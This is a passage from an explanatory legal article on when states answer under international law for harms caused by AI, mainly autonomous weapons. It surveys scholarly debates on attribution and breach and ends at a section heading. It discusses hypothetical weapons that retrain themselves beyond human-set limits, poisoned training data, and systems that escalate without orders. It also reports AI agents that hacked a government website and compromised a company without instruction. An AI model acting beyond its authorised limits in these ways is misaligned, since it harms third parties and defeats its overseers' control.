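# Attributing AI-caused harms to states under the international law of state responsibility

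## When a state answers for a harm under international law

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has committed an international wrong and what it then owes. The same rules apply to a broken trade treaty, a ransacked embassy and a bombed hospital. Lawyers now also apply them to harm involving artificial intelligence. Such harm may come from an autonomous weapon system (a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention), from software that proposes targets to an air force, from a cyber operation that uses AI, or from an AI agent that a private company built and runs.

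The standard statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), known as the ILC Articles. The UN set up the Commission, a body of legal experts, to codify and develop international law. According to Bodansky and Crook's *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, the Commission finished the work, one of its longest and most controversial studies, in August 2001. That December the UN General Assembly commended the articles to governments and left open whether states would ever adopt them formally. The articles are not a treaty, but they have authority because lawyers widely take them to reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2022).

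Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own.

Either element can be present without the other. Suppose army officers in a war send an autonomous drone against an enemy ammunition depot, and it destroys the depot without harming civilians. The attack is the state's act because the officers belong to its army, but there is no breach because an ammunition depot is a lawful target. Now suppose a rebel group with no ties to any government sends the same model of drone into a crowded market. A state that did this would violate international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and requires fighters to distinguish civilians from lawful targets. But the attack is not the act of any state,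 so a state could answer only for a failure of its own, such as neglecting a duty to prevent the attack.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

International law does not generally attribute private conduct to a state. In theory, a state could answer for everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. The International Law Commission (ILC) explained that international law avoids this approach in order to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and to recognise that people who act on their own account are doing so. The conduct of a company's AI system is therefore not attributable to a state merely because the company is registered there. Attribution requires a further link, and the ILC Articles list the links that suffice.

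Article 4 covers state organs, the persons and bodies that form part of the state. These include legislatures, courts, ministries, provincial governments, mayors and ordinary soldiers, whatever their rank or function, as long as they act in an official capacity. Domestic law usually shows who is an organ, but a government cannot avoid responsibility by denying that status to a body that in fact acts as one. Armed forces are the clearest example. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* relies on this article alone to attribute AI-assisted hostilities by the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armies to their states.

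Under Article 5, a state answers for bodies outside its structure when they exercise governmental authority that its law gives them. The Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisons and airlines with delegated powers over immigration. If a railway company has police powers, the state answers for its policing but not for its ticket sales. The body may have full discretion over how it uses the power, and nobody needs to show that the government controlled the particular decision. A contractor whose AI tool decides whom to detain could fall under Article 5 if the law gave the contractor that power, but a contractor that merely sells the tool to the police would not.

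Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ, or of a body that Article 5 covers, is attributed to the state even if the organ or body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided that it acts in its official capacity. The leading decision is the *Caire* case of 1929. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their official status and used means that their position gave them. The rule exists partly because, as the Spanish government pointed out in 1898, there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders, so a state could easily escape responsibility by claiming disobedience.

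Article 8 attributes to a state the conduct of private persons who in fact act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the allegedly wrongful conduct. General support is insufficient. To establish control, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, requires that the state had "effective control" of the operation in question.

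Article 7 does not cover people whose conduct is attributable to the state only under Article 8. Suppose a government tells both a soldier and a hired hacker to use an AI tool to disable a military server, and each uses it on a hospital instead. The soldier's attack is still attributable to the state as long as the soldier was acting in an official capacity. The hacker's probably is not, because a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The Commission would ask whether the attack on the hospital was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the state had effective control over the hacker's operation, the attack would be attributable to the state even though the hacker disobeyed instructions.

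A state can also become responsible for conduct after the fact. Article 11 applies where it "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". The ICJ did not treat the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran by militants in 1979 as an act of Iran, although Iran was at fault for failing to protect the building. Once Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue and other Iranian authorities complied, continuing to hold the embassy and the hostages became an act of the Iranian state. Article 11 requires more than approval, so a government that applauded a private group's AI-run cyberattack would not be responsible for it under that article unless it claimed the attack as its own.

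The remaining grounds cover rarer situations: organs that one state lends to another, private persons who step in where public authority has collapsed, and rebels who go on to form a government. A state is not responsible for conduct that fits none of the grounds for attribution, unless it has given some special undertaking. It may still be responsible under a separate rule, Article 16, for knowingly aiding another state's wrongful act.

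### What makes the conduct a breach

Attribution establishes only that the state acted. Whether it acted wrongly depends on what it had promised or was otherwise bound to do, which the ILC Articles do not cover. Roberto Ago, who gave the project its basic structure, insisted on separating primary rules, which impose obligations such as not directing attacks at civilians, from secondary rules such as the ILC Articles, which set out the consequences of a breach. The Articles, which the Commission adopted in 2001, do not mention AI, but they can apply to it because they take the primary rules as they stand at the relevant time.

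Some primary rules apply before a state uses force. Bo and colleagues distinguish the fundamental rules of international humanitarian law, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, from obligations that help secure compliance with them. These obligations include training the armed forces in the law and, for states that are parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, legally reviewing new weapons. Several of them apply in peacetime, so a state that skipped the required review of an autonomous weapon would be in breach even if it never used the weapon.

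The International Law Commission (ILC) declined to give a general answer on whether a state must be at fault to be responsible. The ILC Articles do not require intent to harm or negligence, but a primary rule may require either. Genocide is the clearest example, since the 1948 convention defines it by the intent to destroy a group. The rule on proportionality in war forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. If nobody could have expected the excessive harm, there may be no breach of that rule, regardless of the number of deaths.

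The same is true of damage. A state that has agreed by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches that obligation by failing to enact it, and no other party needs to show a loss. Other obligations are breached only when some further event occurs.

Under the ILC Articles, whether responsibility requires fault depends on the primary rule. The absence of a general fault requirement therefore does not create strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the actor took proper care. The Articles also recognise circumstances that can stop an act from being wrongful, including consent, self-defence and force majeure. Because the Articles deal only with wrongful acts, states would need a new primary obligation if they wanted to guarantee compensation for AI accidents that break no rule.

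### What the state then owes, and who can make it pay

Responsibility arises as soon as the breach occurs, even without a claim or a judgment. The state must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing, and it remains bound by the rule it broke. If circumstances require, it must also offer assurances and guarantees that it will not repeat the act. In an AI case, this could mean no longer using a targeting system in the kind of operation where it led to unlawful attacks, although the state may be free to choose other means.

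The state must also make full reparation for the injury. The International Law Commission's articles provide first for restitution, which restores the earlier situation, then for compensation for any financially assessable damage that restitution does not cover. Where neither is adequate, the state must give satisfaction, such as an apology. For deaths in an air strike, restitution is impossible, so the dispute will be about compensation and satisfaction. These provisions govern what states owe one another. They do not give the victims a claim, though they do not affect any right the victims may otherwise have.

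Under Article 48, any state may invoke responsibility for the breach of an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, even if the breach did not injure it. Zigane places the fundamental rules of international humanitarian law among these obligations. On this view, an uninjured state could demand an end to unlawful AI-assisted attacks, and reparation in the interest of the civilians whom the rules protect.

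Few such demands reach a court, because international courts can decide a dispute between states only if those states have consented. States can consent to a single case, make a standing declaration, or agree in advance through a treaty. In the *LaGrand* case, Germany could sue the United States for failing to notify the German consulate that German nationals had been arrested, because both states had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty on consular relations. The Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of international humanitarian law, contain no comparable clause, so a government whose citizens die in an AI-assisted strike may have a sound claim but no court that can hear it.

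An injured state can still press the wrongdoer to comply by taking countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards that state. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. Other states may take "lawful measures", which Zigane reads as including a halt to weapons exports or limits on access to digital infrastructure. Zigane concedes that states have been reluctant to use these measures, and puts this down to alliances and the money in the arms trade. Without rulings, most of the disputed points in the law on AI have to be argued from older cases about people.

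### State responsibility and individual guilt

Most of the debate about an "accountability gap" for autonomous weapons began with the question of which person could be convicted of a crime, not whether a state was responsible. A war crimes prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant had the required state of mind. As Bo and colleagues explain, people who develop or use an autonomous weapon could be criminally responsible if they intended to attack protected people, or knew that the weapon would cause excessive civilian harm. The law is unsettled on whether recklessness is enough. An operator who activated a system in good faith, a commander who had no reason to expect its error and an engineer who wrote part of its code years earlier may all lack the required state of mind. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

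A state can be responsible for a harm even if nobody is convicted. State responsibility covers breaches of any binding rule of international humanitarian law, while criminal law covers only certain serious ones. It also takes into account that many people carry out a state's obligations at many stages. One attack can make both an official criminally responsible and the state responsible, and punishing the official does not release the state. The lack of a guilty individual therefore does not by itself leave a gap in the law of state responsibility. In 2022, Bo and colleagues described the question of whether that law has gaps of its own as relatively underexplored.

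### Where AI strains the rules

Allinson (2026) argues in *State Responsibility in Crisis* that the rules grew out of bilateral disputes with identifiable actors and discrete wrongful acts, and fit poorly with conflicts involving private contractors, cyber operations and AI-supported systems. That is too pessimistic for an army that uses its own weapons on its own orders, where Article 4 still largely settles attribution, though the rules are strained in other cases.

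An autonomous weapon attacks when its surroundings match a target profile, so the person who activates it may not know whom or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. A supervisor may have the power to override the system but, because it acts so quickly, too little time to do so. Because AI models are opaque, it is also hard to reconstruct why an attack happened and whether it resulted from an unlawful choice, a careless one or an unforeseeable accident. Private companies that develop these systems make some of the relevant choices too, and their conduct is generally not attributable to the state.

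Three disputes follow. The first is whether an autonomous system's conduct counts as the state's at all, since the ILC's commentary describes an act of the state as something a human being or group does or fails to do. The second is whether an AI system's mistake breaks any rule when nobody intended the harm. The third is how much control is needed for attribution, and what a state must do to prevent harm by others, when the state does not run the AI or nobody can show that it does.

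## Whether an autonomous system's conduct counts as the state's own

When an army's autonomous weapon attacks a target that no soldier chose, lawyers disagree about which human act, if any, makes the attack attributable to the state. Most conclude that the state is responsible, but for different reasons, which lead to different answers for more independent systems and determine which conduct a court would test for a breach.

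### Boutin's search for a human cause

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Bérénice Boutin (2022) argues in detail that AI complicates attribution. Her premise is that a state cannot act by itself. The ILC Articles refer to persons, groups and entities, which she takes to mean human beings acting alone or together, so state responsibility requires human conduct. She then argues that this conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it. If a machine would have done the same thing whatever the officer at the console did, there is arguably no conduct of that officer to attribute.

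Other lawyers think attribution is simple because whatever soldiers do in their official capacity is the state's act, with or without AI. Boutin replies that this assumes there was relevant human conduct, which is the point in doubt. She proposes looking beyond the operator to the people who planned, bought and deployed the system, and works through four kinds of system.

Some systems are under an operator's direct control, such as object-recognition software that helps an operator who can also see the scene. In these cases, attribution to the state is based on the operator's own acts and omissions.

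Other systems run by themselves once activated. An air-defence system in automatic mode, for example, identifies incoming threats and fires at them within set limits. The operator may be able to abort an attack but has little time and little awareness of the situation, so Boutin regards the override as meaningless. Attribution rests on the military or political decision-makers who chose to deploy and activate the system and set its limits.

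A third group of systems works under nominal human supervision, as when targeting software proposes a target and an officer accepts or rejects it. Boutin doubts that anyone can properly assess recommendations that a machine produces at such speed and scale. Attribution rests on the officer's conduct if the officer had real control, and on the decision to adopt and deploy the software if the approval was a formality. The officer and the decision-makers are all state organs under Article 4, so the state is responsible either way.

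Finally, she considers future systems that are fully independent, perhaps even sentient, and that evolve beyond human control. Their link to any human act could be "too vague and weak" to support attribution. She suggests treating such a system as an agent that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, so that Article 8 would apply. Article 7, on acts that exceed authority, might also be relevant. She has reservations because this approach implies that AI systems are independent agents, which lends support to the idea that they have moral agency or legal personality. She would prefer to preserve the role of humans.

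Boutin concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states. She argues that the human link might fail when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate, but she offers another way to hold the state responsible. Some critics have misread her on this point, including Rohit Gupta, who writes in *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, that she "absolves the state" in such cases.

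### Gaeta's reply

In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Paola Gaeta (2024) argues that the use of autonomous weapons poses no attribution problem. She considers "unintended engagements", in which a weapon that relies on machine learning hits something its user did not mean to hit. Armed forces are organs of the state, so under Article 4 their attacks are acts of the state whatever weapon they use. If an ordinary missile malfunctions and hits a house, the army that fired it has still carried out the attack. Gaeta argues that the same is true of an autonomous weapon because, however advanced it is, it remains a tool of the people who use it.

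Gaeta mainly objects to Boutin's use of causation. Boutin accepts the decision to deploy an air-defence system as a sufficient cause when the system fires by itself. Gaeta replies that such a broad idea of causation would also cover the decision to deploy a fully independent system. If it covers every case in which a state organ acts, the test is unnecessary. Boutin could answer that the people who activate an air-defence system also set the limits within which it fires, while the independent system Gaeta imagines could go beyond any limits. Humans do shape the outcome to different degrees in the two cases, but this matters only if attribution depends on causation.

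The drafting history suggests that attribution does not require a causal link. Roberto Ago, on whose reports the Commission based its attribution rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". A state is a legal person and cannot physically do anything, so it acts only because a rule of law treats certain people's acts as its own. The Commission followed Ago, and its commentary bases attribution on legal criteria and "not on the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". Read alone, that phrase could mean only that a causal link is not enough, but Ago's statement also rules it out as a requirement. On Gaeta's account, attribution depends on whether the people involved were performing a function of the state, as the crew of an air-defence battery on duty clearly is. A causal link may still be needed at a later stage, if the rule that the state allegedly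 broke requires damage.

Treaty law supports the same conclusion. Under Article 91 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Some commentators, including the jurist Frits Kalshoven, think this covers even soldiers' private acts, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting privately or officially. That reading goes further than Article 7, because it would make a state responsible if a soldier used an autonomous drone to settle a private feud.

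Gaeta also points out that the rules on prohibited attacks bind the parties to a conflict directly, unlike the duty to rescue people at sea. States must require the masters of ships under their flag to help people in distress, so lawyers debate whether the duty applies to an autonomous ship with no master on board. The ban on attacking civilians does not depend on an intermediary, so an army cannot escape it by removing the human operator.

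Gaeta notes that Article 7 cannot be added to Article 8, on which Boutin relies. This is a serious problem for Boutin's solution. The fully independent system she describes is most likely to cause a dispute when it does something nobody told it to do, and in that case the state's instructions may no longer support attribution. It is also hard to argue that the state controls a system that has, by definition, evolved beyond human control.

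Gaeta ends by warning that violations would become even harder to establish if a state could argue that a strike was the result of software that nobody can explain or predict, and so was not its act. Armies already disclose little about how they conduct attacks. She calls doubts about attribution "a dangerous intellectual exercise". That is harsh on Boutin, who argues for holding the state responsible in all four cases, but Gaeta's legal argument is stronger for weapons that a state's own forces use.

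In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) agree with her about Article 4. They argue that when a military cyber command fields a system, the system's actions are attributable to the state whether a human or a machine carried them out. Yet they also propose a treaty clause that would let a state escape responsibility if it showed that the system met a set standard of human control at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Under Article 7, a state has no such defence when a soldier on duty exceeds orders. The clause could therefore treat states more leniently when they use machines than when they use people.

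### Proposals to treat the system as an agent or organ

Some lawyers would attribute an autonomous system's conduct directly to the state, as if the system were a soldier. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), Magdalena Pacholska proposes this only for "fully autonomous" weapons, which she defines as machine-learning systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework. No such weapons were in use when she wrote, and she notes that many military experts consider them fantasy.

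She thinks existing law would already make the state responsible for them. In her example, villagers carrying machetes for protection flee from an armed group at night. A fully autonomous system guarding a nearby military base mistakes them for attackers and fires. She argues that the base commander's decision to use such a system was wrongful and that the commander is an organ of the state, which is enough for state responsibility without proof of guilt or of a causal link.

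Pacholska worries that if the state's responsibility depends on the commander's wrongful conduct, the commander would have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges. She considers this unfair when a complex weapon has passed its legal review and malfunctions in conditions like those of its tests. She suggests it would be fairer to hold the state responsible for the weapon itself.

Pacholska would treat an autonomous weapon as an agent of the state by reading Article 4 as covering "organs or agents", a phrase that the Commission often used in its commentaries without defining "agent". She takes her definition from the *Reparation for Injuries* opinion of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) understood an agent of the United Nations "in the most liberal sense", as "any person through whom it acts". She admits that the judges had humans in mind, but sees nothing in the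 definition that would exclude an object. She expects little resistance from states, because they would only be accepting responsibility for their own equipment. She also stresses that calling a weapon an agent for this purpose would not give it rights or moral agency.

The Court's definition supports Pacholska's proposal less than she suggests, since it says "any person" and a weapon is not a person. Her argument from fairness is also open to question, because a state can be responsible without the commander being guilty. On Gaeta's account, the attack itself is the state's act, so a court would not have to find that the commander's decision was wrongful. This avoids the unfairness without inventing a new kind of agent. Pacholska acknowledges that her proposal is "entirely de lege ferenda", meaning an argument about what the law should be.

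According to Gupta, Jaemin Lee argues that AI systems may eventually exceed human control so far that they warrant legal personality. It would then be problematic to hold a creator or owner responsible for actions they neither knew of nor controlled. Whether a state is responsible would depend on what kind of thing AI turns out to be. Lee suggests counting an AI system as an "entity" or "organ" under the ILC Articles if the state has delegated authority to it.

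In a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), Samuli Haataja first treats autonomous software as a tool. If officials use it in their official capacity, its effects are attributable to the state even if its programmers did not foresee them. Effects are not attributable if officials use it for purely private ends. His example of private use involves Stuxnet, a computer worm that had infiltrated an Iranian uranium enrichment facility by 2010. He imagines that an official of the state behind the worm secretly altered it to also disrupt a company that competed with the official's family business. Haataja thinks the attack might still appear official, because investigators would trace it to infrastructure associated with that state.

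He then imagines a government that gives software legal personality in its domestic law, perhaps to avoid responsibility for what the software does. He argues that this would not work, because a body's domestic status is not decisive under the ILC Articles. The software could still be an organ of the state, an entity with governmental authority, or a private agent under the state's instructions or control. In his view, the state exercises control in advance, through programming, and the software cannot act outside its instructions because it cannot act contrary to its programming. That last step is doubtful, because a program can do something that its code allows but that no official wanted or asked for, and machine learning makes this more likely.

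Gupta rejects all these proposals as readings of existing law. He argues that the Commission wrote the Articles around human beings and used "organs", "entities" and "groups of persons" to identify the people behind an act. Those who would include machines rely on the absence of a prohibition, but he thinks they need some positive basis in the law of responsibility. His argument is persuasive against Pacholska and Lee. It is less so against Haataja's hypothetical case, where the software is a legal person under domestic law, because the Commission's commentary defines "person or entity" to include any legal person. Gupta would instead rely on the human acts of deploying and using the system, and on a state's separate duty to prevent harm.

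### An airliner shot down in automatic mode

Surface-to-air missiles have destroyed several airliners, including Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Suppose a state at war places an air-defence battery near its border. A general approves automatic mode for the night. The battery commander sets the zone, speeds and headings that count as a threat, and switches the system on. An airliner strays into the zone at a matching speed and heading. The operator has a few seconds to abort but does not react, and a missile brings the airliner down.

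This is the state's act under every theory. Boutin bases attribution on the decisions of the general and the commander, so the operator's failure to abort does not matter. For Gaeta, it would be enough that the armed forces carried out an attack. Pacholska would rely on the commander's decision to use the battery; her proposal about agents would not apply, because the battery stayed within limits that humans had set. For Haataja and Gupta, the battery is a tool that officials deployed and used. Lee's approach might offer an additional basis, if letting the battery decide when to fire amounts to delegating state authority to it.

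Now suppose the software retrains itself on each night's radar data, widens its own threat profile and fires at an airliner well outside the commander's zone, and nobody can stop it. Gaeta's answer stays the same. Boutin could still rely on the decision to field a weapon that changes its own limits. If the link between that decision and the shooting became too weak, she would have to fall back on Article 8, with the difficulties already described. Pacholska would still hold the state responsible through the commander under existing law, but under her proposal the misidentification would be the state's act even if the commander had done nothing wrong. Haataja would say the software was still following its programming. Gupta would attribute only the human decision to deploy the machine, not the machine's conduct as such.

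The theories also differ in what a court would examine next. If the state's act is the decision to use automatic mode, the court would ask whether that decision was lawful given what the general and the commander knew about nearby air traffic. If the act is the attack, the court would ask whether attacking the airliner broke a rule. If the act is the machine's own misidentification, and the relevant rule excuses an honest and reasonable mistake, the court would have to decide whose belief counts. It is unclear what it would mean for a radar classifier, unlike a commander, to honestly believe that an airliner is a bomber. Pacholska leaves for further research how the rules on state organs would apply to a non-human agent.

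The choice between Boutin and Gaeta could also matter when allies operate a weapon together. If officers from one state set the battery's limits and a crew from another switched it on, Gaeta would attribute the attack to the state that directed and launched it. Boutin's reasoning could also extend to the officers' state, because they helped determine what the battery would fire at.

### What states have agreed

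Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts certain weapons. In 2022 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts stated that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including those that may involve autonomous weapons, entails that state's international responsibility. It added that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with international humanitarian law.

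This statement repeats the first of the ILC Articles and applies it to a type of weapon. It does not settle what counts as a wrongful act of the state. A government that denied responsibility for the airliner could accept the statement in full and still argue that the battery's error was not the state's act, or that the error broke no rule.

The GGE on LAWS's later *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 that records provisional consensus, is more specific. It says that international humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". It adds that states remain responsible "for their decisions" about these weapons, and that this should apply across a weapon's whole life cycle.

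The wording makes it harder for a government to blame the software, and it fits poorly with the idea of a machine as an organ or agent. But it does not settle whether Boutin or Gaeta is right. The reference to decisions suits Boutin's emphasis on the people who deploy a weapon, but leaves open whether a strike that nobody decided on is itself the state's act. The GGE on LAWS also agreed provisionally that states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. A state that followed this would not field the self-retraining battery, so the hardest case for attribution would not arise.

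According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, including elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". The agreed text was not yet public when the news agency AFP reported the deal two days later in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Brazil and six other countries proposed that the treaty's review conference launch negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Instead, the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so any one government can also block a rule on attribution.

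## When an AI mistake breaks no rule, and proposals to make states pay

A government can accept that an autonomous weapon's attack was its own act and still deny that the attack was unlawful. Pacholska thinks this is the real gap in state responsibility, and that it has little to do with AI. Armies must distinguish civilians from lawful targets and take feasible precautions, such as verifying a target before attacking it. When she wrote, the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions had been in force for 44 years, but lawyers had rarely asked whether an army breaks the law if it takes every feasible precaution and still attacks civilians by mistake.

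One reason is that such mistakes usually involve carelessness, as in the American air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. When an army fails to check its target properly, lawyers commonly find a breach of both duties, so they do not have to decide how the law would treat a careful army that made the same mistake.

### The villagers at the perimeter

Pacholska uses an example to separate the two questions. State Alpha is fighting an armed group, Beta, which another state controls. An automated gun guards Alpha's base near the front line. Its software picks out people who carry a weapon, come within a set distance and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or keeping off the roads. When villagers carrying machetes flee from Beta towards the base, the system flags them as a possible target. The commander orders lights and audio warnings,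 but the villagers keep coming.

In one variant, the commander asks human sentries to look. They confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the system is fully autonomous and fires without separate confirmation.

Pacholska finds no breach when the sentries have looked, assuming the commander could not feasibly have done more. The commander made an honest and reasonable mistake of fact. Whether the wrong information came from software or from the sentries makes no legal difference, as long as the commander met the duty to verify the target. When the system fires alone, Alpha has not done everything feasible to verify the target, so it has breached both the duty to take precautions and the principle of distinction.

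The duty is to do what is feasible, so a state can breach it even if a proper check would have failed, as the sentries' check failed to protect the villagers. But the finding depends on a human check being feasible. There was time for one at the base, where the commander had already issued warnings. If a missile were seconds away, there might not be time, and a state could argue that letting the system fire alone was the most it could do.

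### Whether the ban on attacking civilians requires intent

The commander's mistake prevents a breach only if the ban on attacking civilians has a mental element. Some scholars, including Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne, think it has none. The first Additional Protocol treats *wilfully* attacking civilians as a grave breach, but the basic rule does not contain the word "wilfully". On this reading, Alpha broke the rule in both variants. Marko Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah reply that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake could negate.

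Pacholska sides with Milanovic and Shah, though she calls the support for their position modest. Her best authority is the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which had the rare power to decide whether a state had violated international humanitarian law. In 2005 it accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia but found no breach, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully.

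The award supports Pacholska's argument less than she suggests, because the commission gave both deliberate targeting and indiscriminate attacks as examples of unlawful acts, and an attack can be indiscriminate without any wish to hit civilians. Shells that miss a military target also raise a different problem from an army that aims at the wrong people. Pacholska also cites a 2017 ruling by the High Court in London on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which described the principle of distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians", but that case was mainly about what counts as a "serious" violation.

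Three governments have taken positions that support Pacholska's argument. Israel has argued that a commander's intent is critical. New Zealand's military manual says that an attack is not unlawful if the commander honestly believed the place was a military target. The American manual requires decisions to be made in good faith and based on the information available at the time. Pacholska found no apparent practice to the contrary, but three states are a small basis for a rule that would apply to all states.

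Another difficulty is that these sources mostly refer to intent, honesty or good faith, while Pacholska needs a rule that excuses only *reasonable* mistakes. If only intent mattered, a careless commander would not violate the principle of distinction, and Pacholska could not find a breach of it when the gun fires on its own. The separate duty to take precautions would still apply. States often compensate victims of honest mistakes without admitting liability, but she does not count this as support for her position, because they pay on the same basis after obvious violations.

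### Starting hostilities by mistake

A mistake can also start a conflict. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) asks whether a state can breach that ban without intending to. Lawyers have given the question little attention because the intention behind a conventional attack is usually plain. In one of Buchan's examples, a state sends a drone into another country to kill a terrorist, but the drone kills a civilian because its facial recognition is faulty. In another, a drone near a border hits someone in a third country. The second case is harder because the state never meant to use force against that country.

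Suppose a state keeps a fleet of armed autonomous underwater vehicles at sea to fire missiles at the source of any actual or imminent attack. The vehicles have passed the navy's standard tests, first during development and then under realistic conditions. Two foreign warships pass peacefully through the state's territorial sea, as they are entitled to do. The vehicles malfunction, classify the ships as an imminent threat and sink them. The developers may have used poor training data or made the system too sensitive. The navy may have misread the test results or sent the vehicles into unsuitable waters. Investigators may never find the cause.

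Whether the state has broken the Charter depends on how much care the law demands. The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a literal reading, a state breaches the ban on the use of force whenever it responds with force to an attack that was not happening, however careful it was, which would be a form of strict liability.

States have generally not taken that view. After an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack. Several other states, including the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Brazil, seemed to agree. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, uses an "objective reasonableness" standard, under which the decision must have been reasonable given the information available at the time. By this standard,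 the sinking might not be a breach if the state had used enough good data, tested the vehicles thoroughly and reviewed their legality. It makes sense to require that state to prove this, because it holds the records.

Milanovic has tentatively defended the excuse for on-the-spot defensive reactions, when there is no time to deliberate. That argument fits a frightened ship's crew better than a navy that had years to design and test its vehicles, so there is a case for a stricter standard of "abundance of caution". Before deploying a system, a state would have to demand very high confidence in its performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it and test it against rival systems. The state with the underwater vehicles would probably fail this standard, since such tests should have exposed the error. But if courts always inferred from an accident that the tests were inadequate, the standard would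 be close to strict liability.

International humanitarian law adds little here. Warships are lawful targets in war, so sinking them would not violate the principle of distinction. The remaining question would be whether the state had properly reviewed the weapon.

Two variations bring in a second state's technology. In the first, a hostile state poisons the vehicles' training data, and the vehicles attack a third country's cruise ship. In the second, the vehicles meet another navy's autonomous vehicles, and the encounter escalates without orders from either government. One side uses sonar and the other jams it. The first side then fires warning shots, and the second sinks the first side's vehicles with missiles.

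| Mistake | Strict liability | Objective reasonableness | Abundance of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction sinks two warships | Breach | Perhaps no breach, if design and testing were careful | Probably a breach |
| Poisoned system attacks a cruise ship | Breach by the state that owns the system | Probably a breach if the poisoning came before testing; less clear if it came later and security was reasonable | Probably a breach, unless security was very high and the attack unforeseeable |
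| Two systems escalate | Depends on whether the warning shots really were an armed attack | Probably unreasonable on both sides, because such encounters are now foreseeable | The same, more clearly |

The state that poisoned the data may be responsible too. If it could foresee that the vehicles would fire on others, there is a good argument that it caused an unlawful use of force.

### Foreseeability and sovereignty

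Nuno Marques (2026), a researcher in law and cybersecurity, would base responsibility on foreseeability rather than intent, because evidence of intent may not exist if nobody can explain why an AI system acted as it did. He argues that a state that deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision should be responsible for the harm that predictably follows. Data poisoning is a well-known technique, so a state could not usually call it an unforeseeable intervention. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal link between the deployment and the harm.

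Marques finds support in the *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, in which the ICJ judged an armed attack by its "scale and effects". That test measures how serious an attack is, not whether a reasonable mistake excuses it. His proposal also leaves open how precisely a state must foresee the harm. Any navy can foresee that some autonomous vehicle will fail one day, but hardly any could foresee that a particular vehicle would misread a particular ship. States would be responsible for almost everything if general foresight were enough, but for very little if they had to foresee the specific failure.

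In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem raises the same question about intrusions that involve no force. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools, and in September the press reported that another OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to. Those agents belonged to a company, but van Benthem asks what would follow if a state's own defensive AI mounted such an operation against another state without the knowledge of the people who had deployed it.

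According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, or by interfering with or usurping inherently governmental functions. Lawyers still dispute whether respect for sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right, and van Benthem assumes that it is. If the rule requires intent, a state does not breach it when its software enters a foreign ministry's network without the state intending it, however badly the state supervised the software. If the rule doesn't require intent, the state could be in breach even if it supervised the software well.

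### Force majeure

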